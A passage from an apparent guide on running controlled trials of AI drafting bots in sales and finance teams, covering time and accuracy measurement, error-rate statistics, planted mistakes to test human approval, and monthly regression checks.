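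The salespeople record how long they spend on each account, including time spent correcting the Bot. A colleague checks 100 emails from each group against their sources, without knowing which a Bot drafted. The colleague counts false statements, messages to the wrong person, and messages to people who were already talking to someone else at the company.

The team should also count meetings, though there will be few. If 5% of accounts normally agree to a meeting, the usual method will produce 22 or 23 from its 450 accounts. A trial of this size would probably detect an increase to 10%, but it couldn't distinguish an increase to 6% from chance. Measuring time and accuracy will give clearer results sooner. The number of accounts has to stay equal in both groups, because otherwise the Bot could get more meetings simply by sending more email.

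The manager should decide beforehand what would count as success. One reasonable standard would be a third less time per account, with no more factual errors than before. The total time should include set-up, which the manager could spread over a year if the team plans to keep the Bot.

### A trial for a finance team

A trial in finance needs a different design, because a single bad invoice can cost more than a hundred dull emails. Bains and colleagues had Billing Bot check contract details and prepare invoices, and that work would suit a trial well.

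The team would start with old contracts for which it already knows the correct invoice, including some that staff originally billed incorrectly. The Bot would have read-only access and would need to find the price, discount and payment terms without seeing the invoices. If it did badly, the team could end the trial before much time or money had been spent.

For the next three months, the Bot and an accountant separately prepare the same 300 invoices a month, and only the accountant's go to customers. A third person examines every difference and decides which version was right. The Bot's error rate is compared with the accountant's, since accountants make mistakes too. The team should count the invoices on which the Bot asked for help separately from those it got wrong without warning, since answering a question takes a few minutes and an unflagged mistake may cost thousands of dollars.

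A first month with no unflagged errors in 300 invoices would be encouraging, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%. Three such months would lower that limit to about 0.3%. Whether this is good enough depends on the size of the invoices, so the team should count the errors and add up the money involved.

Doing everything twice takes more time, so the team can't tell from those three months whether the Bot saves any. In the fourth month, the team would randomly assign half of the invoices to the Bot, with an accountant approving each one, and prepare the rest as usual, using whatever automation the billing software already offers. It would then compare the total cost of each half, including usage charges and the time spent on approvals and corrections.

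The company can also test the approvals in the fourth month. The finance manager plants 20 known mistakes among the Bot's drafts, such as a missing discount or a 30-day term that should be 60. If the accountant approves any of them, the manager removes them before they reach a customer. If the accountant approves five of the 20, the approval step lets through about a quarter of such errors.

Both teams should keep 50 old cases and give them to the Bot again every month, after clearing its memory of earlier attempts. If it suddenly gets more wrong, SpaceXSI has probably changed the model, and the company should go back to checking everything until it knows why.
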